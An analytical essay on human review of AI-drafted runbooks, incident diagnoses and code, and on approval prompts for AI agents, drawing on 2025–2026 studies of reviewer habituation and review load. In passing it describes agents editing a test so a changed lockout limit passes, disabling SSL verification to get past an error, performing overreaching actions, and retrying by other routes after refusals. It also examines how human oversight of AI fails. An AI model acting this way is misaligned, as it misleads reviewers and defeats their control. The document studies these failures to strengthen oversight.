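In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation*, D'Antonio and Xie (2025) had an agent at AWS compare each closed incident with the team's runbooks and suggest edits. One suggested step, apparently borrowed from another service's runbook, was to check a log file that didn't exist for this service. A reviewer noticed and rejected the edit. D'Antonio and Xie conclude that review kept all incorrect information out of the documentation, but they describe no separate check of the edits that reviewers accepted, so they can't know whether errors got through.

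Over the 17 weeks of the study, the team's documentation grew from about 61,000 words to 82,000. All of that text can go out of date, so some participants suggested having the agent regularly compare the runbooks with the system's current behavior. When an AI writes pages faster than the team can rehearse them, this audit may be the only check most pages get after their first review.

### Reviewing a diagnosis during an outage

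Suppose monitoring loses contact with the shop's primary server at 02:14. An AI assistant reads the logs and reports that the server ran out of memory and crashed, citing a memory warning at 02:11 and the absence of log entries after 02:14. This explanation is plausible and fits all the evidence the assistant has, but a failed network switch would explain the silence just as well, because the logs and the monitoring signals travel through the same switch. The memory warning may appear every night.

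To choose between these explanations, the engineer needs evidence from outside the report that would be different if the diagnosis were wrong. A crashed server can't take orders, but if the switch has failed, new orders may still be arriving, and one query from an application server would show them. The query takes less than a minute and could prevent an unnecessary failover. If she accepts the diagnosis and follows the faulty runbook, the two errors together produce the split brain.

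*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used AI agents to diagnose outages, while 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output.

Measured accuracy depends on the task. In Leith's project, about 90% of Claude's diagnoses of root causes were right, judging partly by whether a later fix removed the problem. Most of these problems were bugs in a program that Claude had written, and it could read the code. An outage that involves several teams' systems and incomplete logs is probably harder to diagnose. The 94% that Mao and colleagues report is for following an existing guide, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on faults that no guide covers.

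Scores on test incidents also come from graders who know the answer. *GALA* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses failures in applications made up of many small services. To evaluate it, the researchers gave a language model the true fault and had it write a reference report, so that other models could judge the system's report against it. The engineer on call has no such reference. She can judge whether a diagnosis is coherent, but it may still be wrong.

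One of Leith's examples shows that a single command can disprove a diagnosis. A user couldn't find a file that Claude had mentioned, and Claude explained that the file was in its separate workspace. Shortly afterwards, Claude ran the same command in that workspace and got the same error, but it didn't appear to notice that this disproved its explanation. The file had never existed because earlier attempts to create it had failed without any warning.

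In *AI code causes real world production outages*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that 93% of 300 senior engineering leaders said an AI hallucination had led to an incorrect diagnosis of an issue's root cause. They worked at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software, and answered in July and August 2026. The debugging company Undo commissioned the survey from the research firm Coleman Parkes. Undo sells AI-powered root-cause analysis, as InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) notes, so it benefits if customers distrust diagnoses from other AI tools.

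As with New Relic's survey of production failures, the share of respondents with at least one case is a poor guide to the error rate. If each company had used AI for 200 diagnoses, an error rate of 1.3% would give about 93% of them at least one wrong diagnosis. A far higher error rate would also fit the survey result. The figure does show that wrong diagnoses are a familiar problem in large companies and that at least some of them misled people. It doesn't show how many were caught by a reviewer before anyone acted on them.

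Some products now leave less time for such a check. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes a new NeuBird product in which an AI agent leads the incident response and calls in people when it needs their judgment. NeuBird's president talks about root causes and speed but gives no accuracy figures. If a team using such a product keeps a list of actions that need human review, promoting a standby belongs on that list.

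A successful repair doesn't prove the diagnosis either. Restarting a server fixes many faults for a while, whatever caused them. If the engineer restarts the primary and the connection happens to recover at the same time, the incident report will probably blame memory. The team may then buy more memory and leave the faulty switch in place.

### How an unchecked page spreads its error

An AI that writes runbooks from past incidents could turn that incident report into a page called "Primary unreachable: check memory and restart". An assistant that searches the company's documentation could later find the page and give the same advice for another database. A reviewer looking for confirmation would then find it in the report, the runbook and the assistant's answer, although all three depend on one guess that nobody checked.

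*From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* found that coding agents read instruction files and notes they wrote themselves. D'Antonio and Xie advise against giving an agent direct access to its own earlier feedback, because it can become convinced by its mistakes and suggest bad solutions.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) tested how agents handle outdated documentation. They took three outdated lines from the instruction files of real projects, which agents read at the start of every session, and had two models fix bugs with each line left as it was, corrected or removed. The lines came from the projects' maintainers, so the experiment is about wrong documentation in general, not AI drafts. One line gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved, and agents used that command in 78 of 80 runs. They nearly always fixed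 the bug anyway, but none of them corrected the file, so the next agent would run into the same problem. Another line gave an old path for some code, but no agent went there because the tasks didn't require it. An error in a document can therefore stay hidden until somebody has a task that depends on it.

The agents in that experiment took at most about two extra actions per run, because they could tell from the missing folder that something was wrong. An agent following the failover runbook would get no such warning. Promoting the standby and isolating the old primary would both succeed, and the agent could report that it had completed every step.

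After correcting an incorrect page, someone also has to look for the pages and saved answers that copied it, which is much easier if each page names its sources. It also helps to put the date of the last rehearsal at the top of each runbook and to keep unreviewed drafts out of the folders that AI assistants search. A reviewer who finds two pages that agree can then check whether anyone has tested either one, or whether one was copied from the other.

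## Whether reviewers stay attentive

A reviewer who knows that the audit records must be kept can still approve a command that deletes them if she has stopped reading closely. The detection rate depends on attention as well as knowledge, and attention may fade after a run of good AI drafts. The evidence comes from surveys in which reviewers describe their own habits, short experiments, and months of GitHub records. Nearly all of it concerns code or approval prompts, so applying it to runbooks and diagnoses takes some guesswork.

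### What reviewers say about themselves

Reviewers mostly say they are harder on AI-written code than on code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners matching questions about changes written by people and by AI. This appears to be the same survey that produced the findings on who bears the burden of review. Of the practitioners, 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving an AI's change, 27.6% about the same and 11.3% less. When one part of a change seemed probably right but they had no time to verify it, 43.9% would block the change if an AI wrote it and 19.4% if a person did.

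Respondents also described checking an AI's changes more laboriously than a person's. For an AI's change, 55.2% said they usually feel ready to approve once they have reasoned through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for a person's change. Fewer rely mainly on tests that cover the risky behavior when the change is an AI's (23.8%) than when it is a person's (41.0%).

Experience seems to soften these attitudes very little. Respondents who had reviewed more AI-written changes reported only a slightly smaller gap between their trust in people and their trust in AI (a correlation of −0.13). Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that experienced code reviewers ask for less extra explanation of AI changes than newer reviewers do.

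These answers show what reviewers think careful review should look like, but not how often it happens, because reviewers may not notice when their attention slips. Reasoning through every critical case is also slow, so it's tempting to skip when a draft looks fine.

### What people do in experiments

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) compared what reviewers say with where they look. In it, 32 practitioners from 20 software organisations each reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI. Each passage carried the label for some participants but not others, so they could separate the effect of the label from that of the code.

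Participants looked longer at the labelled passages. The label added about five seconds to an average of 15 on a six-line passage, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length with or without the label. Short jumps suggest reading line by line and long ones suggest skimming, so the researchers concluded that the label made reviews longer but not more thorough. That conclusion may be too strict, since someone who looks at a passage for 60% longer could well be thinking harder about it.

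We can't tell from the experiment, because the researchers planted faults in the files but didn't score who found them. The label was also conspicuous and new. In a team whose agents write most of the code, nearly every draft would carry it, so it would probably stop drawing extra attention. The prompt included in the label may have a more lasting benefit. Fourteen participants used it in their review, and some checked whether the code matched the prompt. That is a good habit for scripts too, although the administrator's request for a log clean-up didn't mention the audit folder either.

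*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 385 developers reviewed a change that included a small proposed edit they could accept or reject with one click. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the edit to either a person or an AI. Developers accepted wrong edits more often when the code was complex. The AI label had no statistically supported effect, and the researchers found no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. The label could still have a small effect, but the results suggest that simplifying drafts would help teams more than labelling them.

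An authorship label can still change a reviewer's decision when both options are acceptable. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 79 students and 14 professionals four real vulnerabilities in Java programs, with two AI-written fixes for each. After participants had picked a fix, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one and an AI the other, and let them change their minds. Participants switched 17.2% of the time when they thought they had picked the AI's fix and 6.5% when they thought they had picked the person's. The professionals switched equally rarely in both cases, but they made only 28 choices of each kind, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

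The researchers had checked that all the fixes worked, so switching never corrected an error. Switching shows some prejudice against AI, which doesn't necessarily make a reviewer careful.

The experiment's questionnaire also contained eight easy questions about the fixes, such as the name of a newly added method, to check that participants were reading them. In 26 of the 119 responses from people who had agreed to the use of their data, the participant failed at least five of the eight. The researchers discarded these responses, but these participants had still chosen a fix every time. They were apparently all students, many working for bonus points.

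Professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students. Everyone knew that the fixes had passed the relevant tests. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals took security for granted because of the tests and concentrated on other qualities, such as good coding practice. If so, passed tests can lead experienced reviewers to pay less attention to what the tests didn't cover.

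### 400 reviewers over seven months

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour, while habituation may take weeks. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub between January and July 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews. They sorted the reviews into ten groups by how much experience the reviewer already had with such pull requests. From the least to the most experienced group, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, the rate of change requests fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

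The increase is smaller, at 6.7 points, between the first and second halves of each person's reviews. Among reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. The changes stayed about the same size. The approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Approval also followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the date. This is evidence against the idea that reviewers were responding to better agents, since the agents improved for everyone at once.

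But people who work with an agent for months also get better at telling it what they want, and many write down project rules for it to follow. The agent's later drafts would deserve approval more often, and the improvement would depend on how long each person had used the agent, not on the calendar date. This could explain part of the increase in approvals, because the reviewer of an agent's change is often the person who asked for it. The drop in comments doesn't rule this out, since a reviewer has less to say about a better draft. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and they accept that more approvals would be reasonable if the code improved.

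Reviewers also responded more slowly. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time is probably waiting, but nobody recorded how long people spent reading.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, examined whether the same 400 reviewers wrote vaguer comments over time, which might be a sign of habituation. Across 10,104 comments, they found no decline on any of four measures. For example, 73% of the comments in the earliest group contained an instruction, a question or a piece of code, compared with 71% in the latest, and the average length stayed at about 17.5 words. A more sensitive comparison did show that each reviewer's comments changed over time, but in different ways for different reviewers.

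Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were about as specific as before. This makes it somewhat less likely that habituation is the whole explanation, but doesn't rule it out, because a person who approves a change without reading it usually leaves no comment to analyse. For the same reason, a manager can't count on spotting habituation by watching for comments to get shorter or vaguer.

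### How coverage can rise while scrutiny falls

A larger share of agent-written changes began to get human review, even as some reviewers may have been reading less closely. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Mellon University study *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the same as for human-written ones. They note that this trend runs opposite to the habituation Yu and colleagues reported.

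Both findings can be true, because Agarwal and colleagues counted how many changes had a human review, while Yu and colleagues looked at what reviewers did with each change. Suppose a team goes from reviewing half of its AI drafts to reviewing 86%, but the same three people do all the reviews and their detection rate drops from 60% to 35%. The team catches about 30% of its errors both before and after. The detection rates are invented, but the coverage figures are close to those from GitHub.

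The two studies also cover largely different months. Yu and colleagues' data end in July 2025, around the start of the decline that Agarwal and colleagues describe. Some projects may have noticed that they were merging too much unread code and tightened their rules. Neither study measured a detection rate, so we can't tell from them whether the extra reviews caught more errors.

### Who counts as an independent reviewer

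Figures for review coverage depend on whether a developer's check of their own agent's work counts as review. Agarwal and colleagues found that in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. The corresponding figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

Whether agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones can depend on how the requester is counted. In a hypothetical example, colleagues review 65 of 100 human-written changes. Of 100 agent-written changes, a colleague reviews 45, only the requester reviews 40, and nobody reviews 15. If the requester counts as an independent reviewer because the agent wrote the code, 85% of the agent-written changes had an independent review, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. If the requester counts as the author, the figure for agent-written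 changes falls to 45%. Agarwal and colleagues report that their comparison reverses in this way.

Whether to count a requester's own review depends on the kind of error. An administrator who reads a script she requested can catch the model's mistakes, such as a missing pair of quotation marks, but she is much less likely to notice a mistake in her request. If she forgot about the audit records when she asked for the script, she may well forget them again when she reads it. A team that records requesters' reviews separately from colleagues' reviews can see how much of each kind of protection it has.

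Many recorded reviews also come from AI systems. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared 9,616 agent-written and 5,574 human-written pull requests from the same GitHub projects. The table gives shares of all these pull requests, calculated from the study's counts.

| Who reviewed the pull request | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
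| Anyone, including AI systems | 71% | 65% |
| At least one person | 30% | 31% |
| Only people | 6% | 17% |

Agents' changes got more checking than people's when every recorded review is counted, but there was almost no difference when only reviews in which a person took part are counted. Purely human review was much rarer for agents' changes, but that is a harsh standard, since a person may read just as carefully after an AI has commented. The pull requests come from the same collection that Yu and colleagues used, so they mostly predate the rise in human review.

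People's comments on the two kinds of change differed more clearly. About a quarter of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failing style check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-written changes. This doesn't prove that people looked less closely at agent-written changes, since a useful instruction may follow from careful reading. But a count of comments treats a request to fix the spacing the same as a warning about a missing backup.

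### When almost every draft is correct

Whatever happened on GitHub, there is good reason to expect attention to fade as models improve, because careful reading will turn up errors less often. Suppose one draft in 100 contains an error, and a careful reviewer would find it 60% of the time. She would find an error in about one draft out of 167, which at 20 drafts a day is one every eight working days or so. On nearly all the other drafts, quickly clicking "Approve" has the same visible result as reading carefully and takes less effort.

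A manager can't quickly tell from a reviewer's results whether she is still reading. A careful reviewer has a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong in 100 drafts. That chance doesn't fall below 5% until about 500 drafts, so at 20 drafts a day a manager would wait about five weeks before having reason to be suspicious that she had found nothing.

People also seem to get worse at finding things they seldom see. In an experiment published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, volunteers looked for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. The volunteers searched each picture for a few seconds, whereas a reviewer has to understand a script, so the percentages don't apply to IT work. The tendency probably does, because a reviewer also has to decide when to stop looking, and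 it is natural to stop sooner after a long run of clean drafts.

Attention can also decline within a single session. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* cites the psychologist Mackworth's research on people watching for rare signals over long periods. Fagan set a two-hour limit on code inspections after similar experience. A break helps with tiredness, but the errors reviewers are looking for remain just as rare.

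Automation bias adds to the problem because an AI draft often comes with a confident explanation of why it is right. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research and found this bias in experts as well as beginners, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent it, so a notice telling reviewers to stay alert is unlikely to help much.

Still, a more accurate model doesn't make a team less safe if the number of drafts stays the same. Suppose errors fall from ten per 100 drafts to one, and the reviewer stops reading the drafts. One error now escapes, compared with four when she was catching 60% of the ten. Her inattention cancels only part of the better model's benefit. It matters most if the remaining error is severe, such as one that deletes a database.

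A team can counteract the rarity of errors by planting some. Airport security similarly adds false images of weapons to X-rays of bags. If a team put a known error into one draft in 20, and told its reviewers so, someone who reads 20 drafts a day would have one to find each day on average. The team could also estimate how often its reviewers catch such errors. If they found 24 out of 40 planted errors, their detection rate for such errors would probably be between 43% and 75%.

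The planted errors should resemble the ones the team worries about, such as a deletion that goes ahead after a failed backup. Planting spelling mistakes would only train reviewers to look for more of them. The system also has to stop every planted error from reaching production, even if the reviewer misses it.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and auditing anyone with a long run of approvals. But when errors are rare, careful reviewers will also have long runs of approvals, so the audit has to examine the drafts, not just count approvals. Rotation can also make reviews less useful, as Czerwonka and colleagues found that reviewers new to a piece of code made fewer useful comments on it.

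### How often people grant approval prompts

Habituation is a particular risk with approval prompts because a single session can produce dozens of them. Anthropic has reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, but this figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, since a careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly every request were harmless. A more useful measure is how often people approve requests they have reason to refuse.

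*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which overstepped its task. In two of the three conditions, all seven led to a prompt, and participants approved 40.3% and 46.1% of these prompts. In the third, participants had written their own rules for what the agent could do, and they approved 66.8%.

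Part of that difference arose because the rules had already blocked some actions that people would have refused. With those included, along with the few that the rules allowed automatically, the agent carried out 148 of 245 overreaching actions. That's 60%, still higher than the approval rate in either of the other conditions.

Participants who had written rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, while those in one of the other conditions had to decide on all 18 actions. So showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee more careful answers. Perhaps the rules made people feel protected, and they assumed that any action they were still asked about was safe. Some participants may also have been happy for the agent to do more than they had asked, in which case their approval wasn't a lapse of attention.

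Some people don't seem to read approval prompts at all. Of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read them carefully, while 13 said they use "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but the habit matters because one such click can approve many later commands in advance. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A vendor that used past approvals to decide which prompts to remove could therefore remove the wrong ones.

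Even an attentive person may be unable to tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user approval was a factor in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script it runs could contain anything. A few reports involved both problems. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

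Better prompts could solve part of this. The administrator could judge her `find` command more easily if the prompt showed how many files it would delete and from which folders. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts also show whether the user can recover from the action. More choices may also help, because people who can pick only "once" or "always" will tend to pick "always" when they are busy. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that offers permissions between those two extremes, and participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often as with ordinary prompts.

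Reviewers also have more reason to click "Yes" if they learn that "No" only leads to another request. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several requests, but the agent carried on with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still stayed within the limits set by those refusals.

### Losing the skill to review

Attention is of little use to a reviewer who can't recognize a mistake, and Bainbridge feared this loss of skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 trial published by Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz soon afterwards, the AI group scored 50% on average, about a quarter lower than the other group's 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the quizzed skill closest to review.

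The trial measured what people learned in a single session, so it doesn't show that experienced programmers forget what they already know. Participants were also writing code with AI help, which may teach more or less than reviewing a finished draft. Those who asked the assistant to explain things generally scored better than those who left the work to it.

A junior administrator who has approved clean-up scripts but never written one could read every line of the next script and still not realise that `$LOG_DIR` might be empty. Most of the surveyed reviewers say they rely on reasoning through critical cases, but she would struggle to do this for cases she has never met. Her team could have her write one script a week before she looks at the AI's version. At half an hour each, this would take about 26 hours a year. She would then compare the two scripts and, wherever they differed, work out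 which one was wrong.

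## What happens when review is rushed or skipped

Even a skilled, attentive reviewer can read only a limited amount of code in a day. In a hypothetical example, a team and its agents change 3,000 lines a day. Its reviewers have four hours a day between them and cover 300 lines an hour when they read carefully, so they can properly read 1,200 lines, or 40% of the total. To get through all 3,000, they would have to read 750 lines an hour.

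If the team reads carefully and holds back the drafts it hasn't read, the queue grows by 1,800 lines a day. After a five-day week, the backlog would take 30 hours to read, which is seven and a half days of the team's review time, and new changes would keep arriving. Few managers would accept that, so the team will probably release some drafts unread or read faster.

Line count is a rough measure of the work in operations. A one-line deletion command can need more thought than 500 generated lines of nearly identical server names, so an operations team would do better to count hours.

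### What faster reading misses

The research on reading speed concerns code that people wrote long before coding agents existed. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites a 1991 study by Russell in which inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines when they read 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. The table applies these rates to a team with four hours for review.

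| Lines read per hour | Lines read in four hours | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 600 | 22 |
| 450 | 1,800 | 27 |
| 750 | 3,000 | 24 |

The fastest readers found about a fifth as many errors per line as the slowest, but they covered five times as many lines, so they found about as many errors in total. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) cites a study by Basili and Perricone in which faster inspection did even better. When inspectors went from 50 lines an hour to 200, the rate of errors they found fell from 1.6% to 0.6%, but they still found more errors per hour.

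On these figures, having too few hours matters more than how the team uses them. If all 3,000 lines were as faulty as the code Russell's slowest inspectors read, they would contain at least 111 errors. The reviewers would miss about three quarters or more of those errors at any of the three speeds.

When time is short, reading part of the work carefully is better than skimming all of it. Fast readers probably find mostly what is visible at a glance, such as an unquoted variable, which an automated checker could have found. A skim also leaves all the work approved without anyone knowing which parts were read carefully. A team that carefully reads 1,200 of 3,000 lines knows which 1,800 it hasn't read, and can hold those back or test them harder. It can also choose the riskiest drafts to read first.

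The effect of haste may be smaller than these studies suggest, because inspectors are likely to speed up when the code is simple, and simple code has fewer errors. Inspectors have often gone faster than the textbooks recommend. *Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) reports a speed of about 630 lines an hour and describes it as consistent with experience in industry. That count included blank lines and comments, and checklists directed each inspector to particular parts of the code.

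### Review load in 2026

Most current figures on review load come from companies that sell products for managing it. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams, tracked 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) quotes its results from March. As teams went from low to high use of AI, the median review took 5.4 times as long, incidents per pull request more than tripled, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

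Osmani finds the last figure the hardest to dismiss, because nobody had decided to stop reviewing. Reviewers fell behind, and merging unread changes became normal, even in teams with disciplined engineering practices. But these teams also merged considerably more pull requests overall, so if the 31.3% is a rise in the number of unreviewed merges, their share may not have risen. In the open-source projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the share of agent-written changes with no human review fell sharply. The longer review times are also ambiguous, since a change that waits three days for a ten-minute reading may count as a three-day review.

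Osmani also cites GitClear, another company that analyses programmers' work. It found that daily AI users produce about four times as much raw output as non-users, but are only about 12% more productive than they were a year earlier. He concludes that reviewers have to read four times the code for a tenth more value. This conclusion combines a comparison between different people with a comparison of the same people over time. The daily users may have written far more than their colleagues before they had AI, so the figures don't show that any team's review load has quadrupled.

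CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, analyzed 28 million automated runs in a study cited by the technology publisher O'Reilly. Overall activity rose by 59%, but the median team's activity on its main branch, the shared version of the code, fell by 7%. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Slow reviews or failed builds could explain why more work is being started but less is reaching the main branch.

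Nearly 10,000 pull requests a week go through Datadog, a monitoring company, according to AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them would take 2,500 hours a week, or six hours each for about 417 people. A big company may well have that many reviewers, so the volume alone doesn't prove that they can't keep up. AAIF's concern is that people can't spot every missing timeout or change in behaviour that might cause an outage. More review time would only partly solve that problem.

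Velosa cites a year-long study of 300 engineers at a large technology company, in which the time to complete a review fell by 31.8% when the company had integrated AI properly. Shorter reviews aren't necessarily worse, but the figure doesn't measure how many errors the reviewers found. By contrast, Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports that teams surveyed by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, said the volume of generated changes slows reviews and makes reliability hard to assess.

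### Code released before anyone understood it

In the Undo survey cited earlier on wrong diagnoses, 81% of the 300 engineering leaders had experienced a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, Stokel-Walker reports. The leaders also said that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before their teams fully understood it.

The 35% estimate is worrying, but it is hard to interpret without the same figure for human-written code. Few teams fully understood all of their software before AI, especially code written by former colleagues. "Fully" is also a high standard, because a reviewer could know enough about a change to approve it safely without being able to explain every line.

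According to the same survey, engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 producing code, and 79% of leaders said releases come no faster than before AI. Both findings are consistent with the idea that teams save time on writing and review but lose it later to fixing the code. The survey can't establish this, though, because it didn't track teams from before they adopted AI, and debugging has always taken up much of a programmer's week.

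Other vendors report similar results. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* describes a March 2026 survey of 500 US engineers and engineering leaders, in which one in four reported a complete outage caused by AI-generated code. In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of technology leaders reported more incidents once AI code was in use, and about 62% said their teams ship such code without checking it line by line. IT Brief UK words the second finding more mildly, saying that teams "often" trust the code enough to ship it this way. The 62% would also include teams that read the risky parts of every change and skip the rest.

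All these companies sell products for dealing with faulty code. Their surveys are better evidence that the problem is common than that it is getting worse.

### When nobody reads the draft

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to tidy up the backup schedule, and the agent's pull request removes a job that looks like a duplicate but is one database's only backup job. The pull request waits four days because the one colleague who knows the system is busy, and then the engineer merges it without review. The database no longer has backups, and nobody finds out until someone needs to restore it.

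A merge without an approval is the easiest failure to find, because the version control system can list every case. Commands typed straight into a terminal are much harder to trace, because they may leave only a line in the shell's history, which doesn't show whether anyone thought about the command before running it.

A team may also choose to leave some drafts unread. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. Chen writes detailed plans beforehand and has built an automated check that every change must pass. The record of such a change would look much like that of the backup schedule, so a team that exempts drafts from review should label them so that any unlabelled change without an approval can be recognised as a mistake.

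### Skimming a long change

A reviewer with ten minutes to check 400 lines will read the description, scroll through the lines looking for anything odd, and approve them. AI drafts are easy to skim because the layout is neat and the names make sense. Suppose the 400 lines are new settings for the company's web servers, and one of them is `verify_ssl: false`. The agent added it to get past an expired certificate on a test server. In production, it stops the servers from checking the identity of the systems they connect to.

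A skimmed review leaves the same approval record as a careful one, except for its timing. A reviewer who opens a 400-line change at 14:02 and approves it at 14:05 appears to have read 8,000 lines an hour, but she may have read it that morning in another program. The recorded time can also be too long if a reviewer leaves the page open over lunch. Nor do timestamps show whether a reviewer skimmed because she was short of time or because she had grown used to approving changes. A manager would learn more by asking her what the change does.

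### Passing tests in place of reading

A system might lock an account after five wrong passwords, and an agent might change the limit to 50 while fixing something else. A test that expects five then fails, so the agent edits it to expect 50. The reviewer sees that all the tests have passed and approves the change. Osmani warns about this pattern and advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code.

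When a change alters both the code and its tests, an approval seconds after the tests finish is one sign that review was rushed or skipped. Many such changes are legitimate, because a new requirement usually needs a new test, but the reviewer has to find out whether anyone asked for the new behaviour.

Reading code and testing it caught different errors long before AI. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) reports that in Fagan's 1976 study at IBM, inspections found 38 defects per thousand lines and unit tests, which check small parts of a program, found 8. The inspections came first and left fewer defects for the tests to find, so these figures don't show that reading is nearly five times as good.

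Lightrun's *The State of AI-Powered Engineering 2026* (2026) reports that 43% of AI-generated code needs manual debugging in production even after passing quality checks. The figure may be too high, since it comes from a survey of 200 operations leaders and Lightrun sells tools for debugging live systems. Still, few of the leaders seem to think passing a test is enough.

### The requester approves the result alone

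An administrator asks for a script that disables every account nobody has used for 90 days. She checks the date calculation, tries the script on a test system and approves it. On Monday, the nightly payroll transfer fails because it runs under an account that never logs in the way a person does. A colleague on parental leave is locked out too. The script correctly implemented her request, but the request should have made exceptions for service accounts and people on leave.

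Someone who has spent an hour prompting an agent wants the result to be right. She has read the agent's explanations along the way, and if the script runs, she may naturally feel that the work is finished.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) describes old data from one organisation, where developers who reviewed their own code found 14% of the defects on average, while colleagues who inspected it found 68%. But the developers read over 700 lines an hour and their colleagues a little over 200, so some of the gap must come from speed, and it's impossible to tell from the figures how much. The developers had also written the code, whereas the administrator comes to the agent's script with fresher eyes.

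A rushed or skipped review may not be visible in the record. If the system lists the AI agent as the author and the administrator as the approver, the record shows two names even though only one person was involved.

### Many changes approved at once

A rushed reviewer might open three of 30 AI-written firewall rule updates, find nothing wrong and approve all 30. If exactly one update is faulty, a random sample of three has a one in ten chance of including it.

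Even a reviewer who opens all 30 changes may judge each one separately and miss how they interact. For example, one change moves the backups to a new server on Sunday, and another closes the old server's connection today. Each is fine by itself, but together they leave two nights without a backup. Releasing everything at once also makes a failure harder to trace, because any of the 30 changes could be the cause, and the team may have to undo good changes to remove the bad one.

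When a reviewer approves changes in a batch, the approvals usually fall within the same minute. This doesn't prove carelessness, because the reviewer may have spent hours reading the changes before approving them all at the end. Comments spread over those hours would support that explanation. As a simple precaution, the changes can be released in small groups with a pause between them, which limits the effect of a fault and leaves fewer possible causes.

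### Release now, review later

A team under pressure may publish a draft and promise to check it next week. Once the draft is in use, nobody is waiting for the review, so new drafts that are holding people up are likely to come first.

Reviewers are also likely to be more lenient when they read a draft after release. By then, rejecting it means undoing something that appears to be working and that other changes may already depend on, rather than just giving its author more work. Suppose an AI-written monitoring rule silences a noisy disk alarm, and nobody reviews it for two weeks. The lack of alarms makes the rule look like a good idea, even though it also silences the alarm for a disk that is nearly full.

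Late checks leave review comments dated after the release, or a growing list of open tasks called "review later". A late check is still worth doing when a draft is easy to undo, but for the log clean-up script it could only show which audit records were gone.

### How emergency changes are meant to work

Sometimes waiting is the greater risk. If an online shop can't take payments, or attackers are already using a flaw, an hour's delay may do more harm than an imperfect fix. ITIL, a widely used framework for running IT services, therefore treats emergency changes as a separate type with faster approval. Procedures vary, but a sound one has roughly these steps:

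1. Someone with the authority to do so declares an emergency, using written criteria such as an outage that affects customers.
2. The engineer writes down the commands and how to reverse them.
3. A second person on call reads them before they run.
4. The engineer runs them and keeps a record of exactly what happened.
5. Within a day or two, somebody carries out the checks that the team skipped and can order it to reverse the change.

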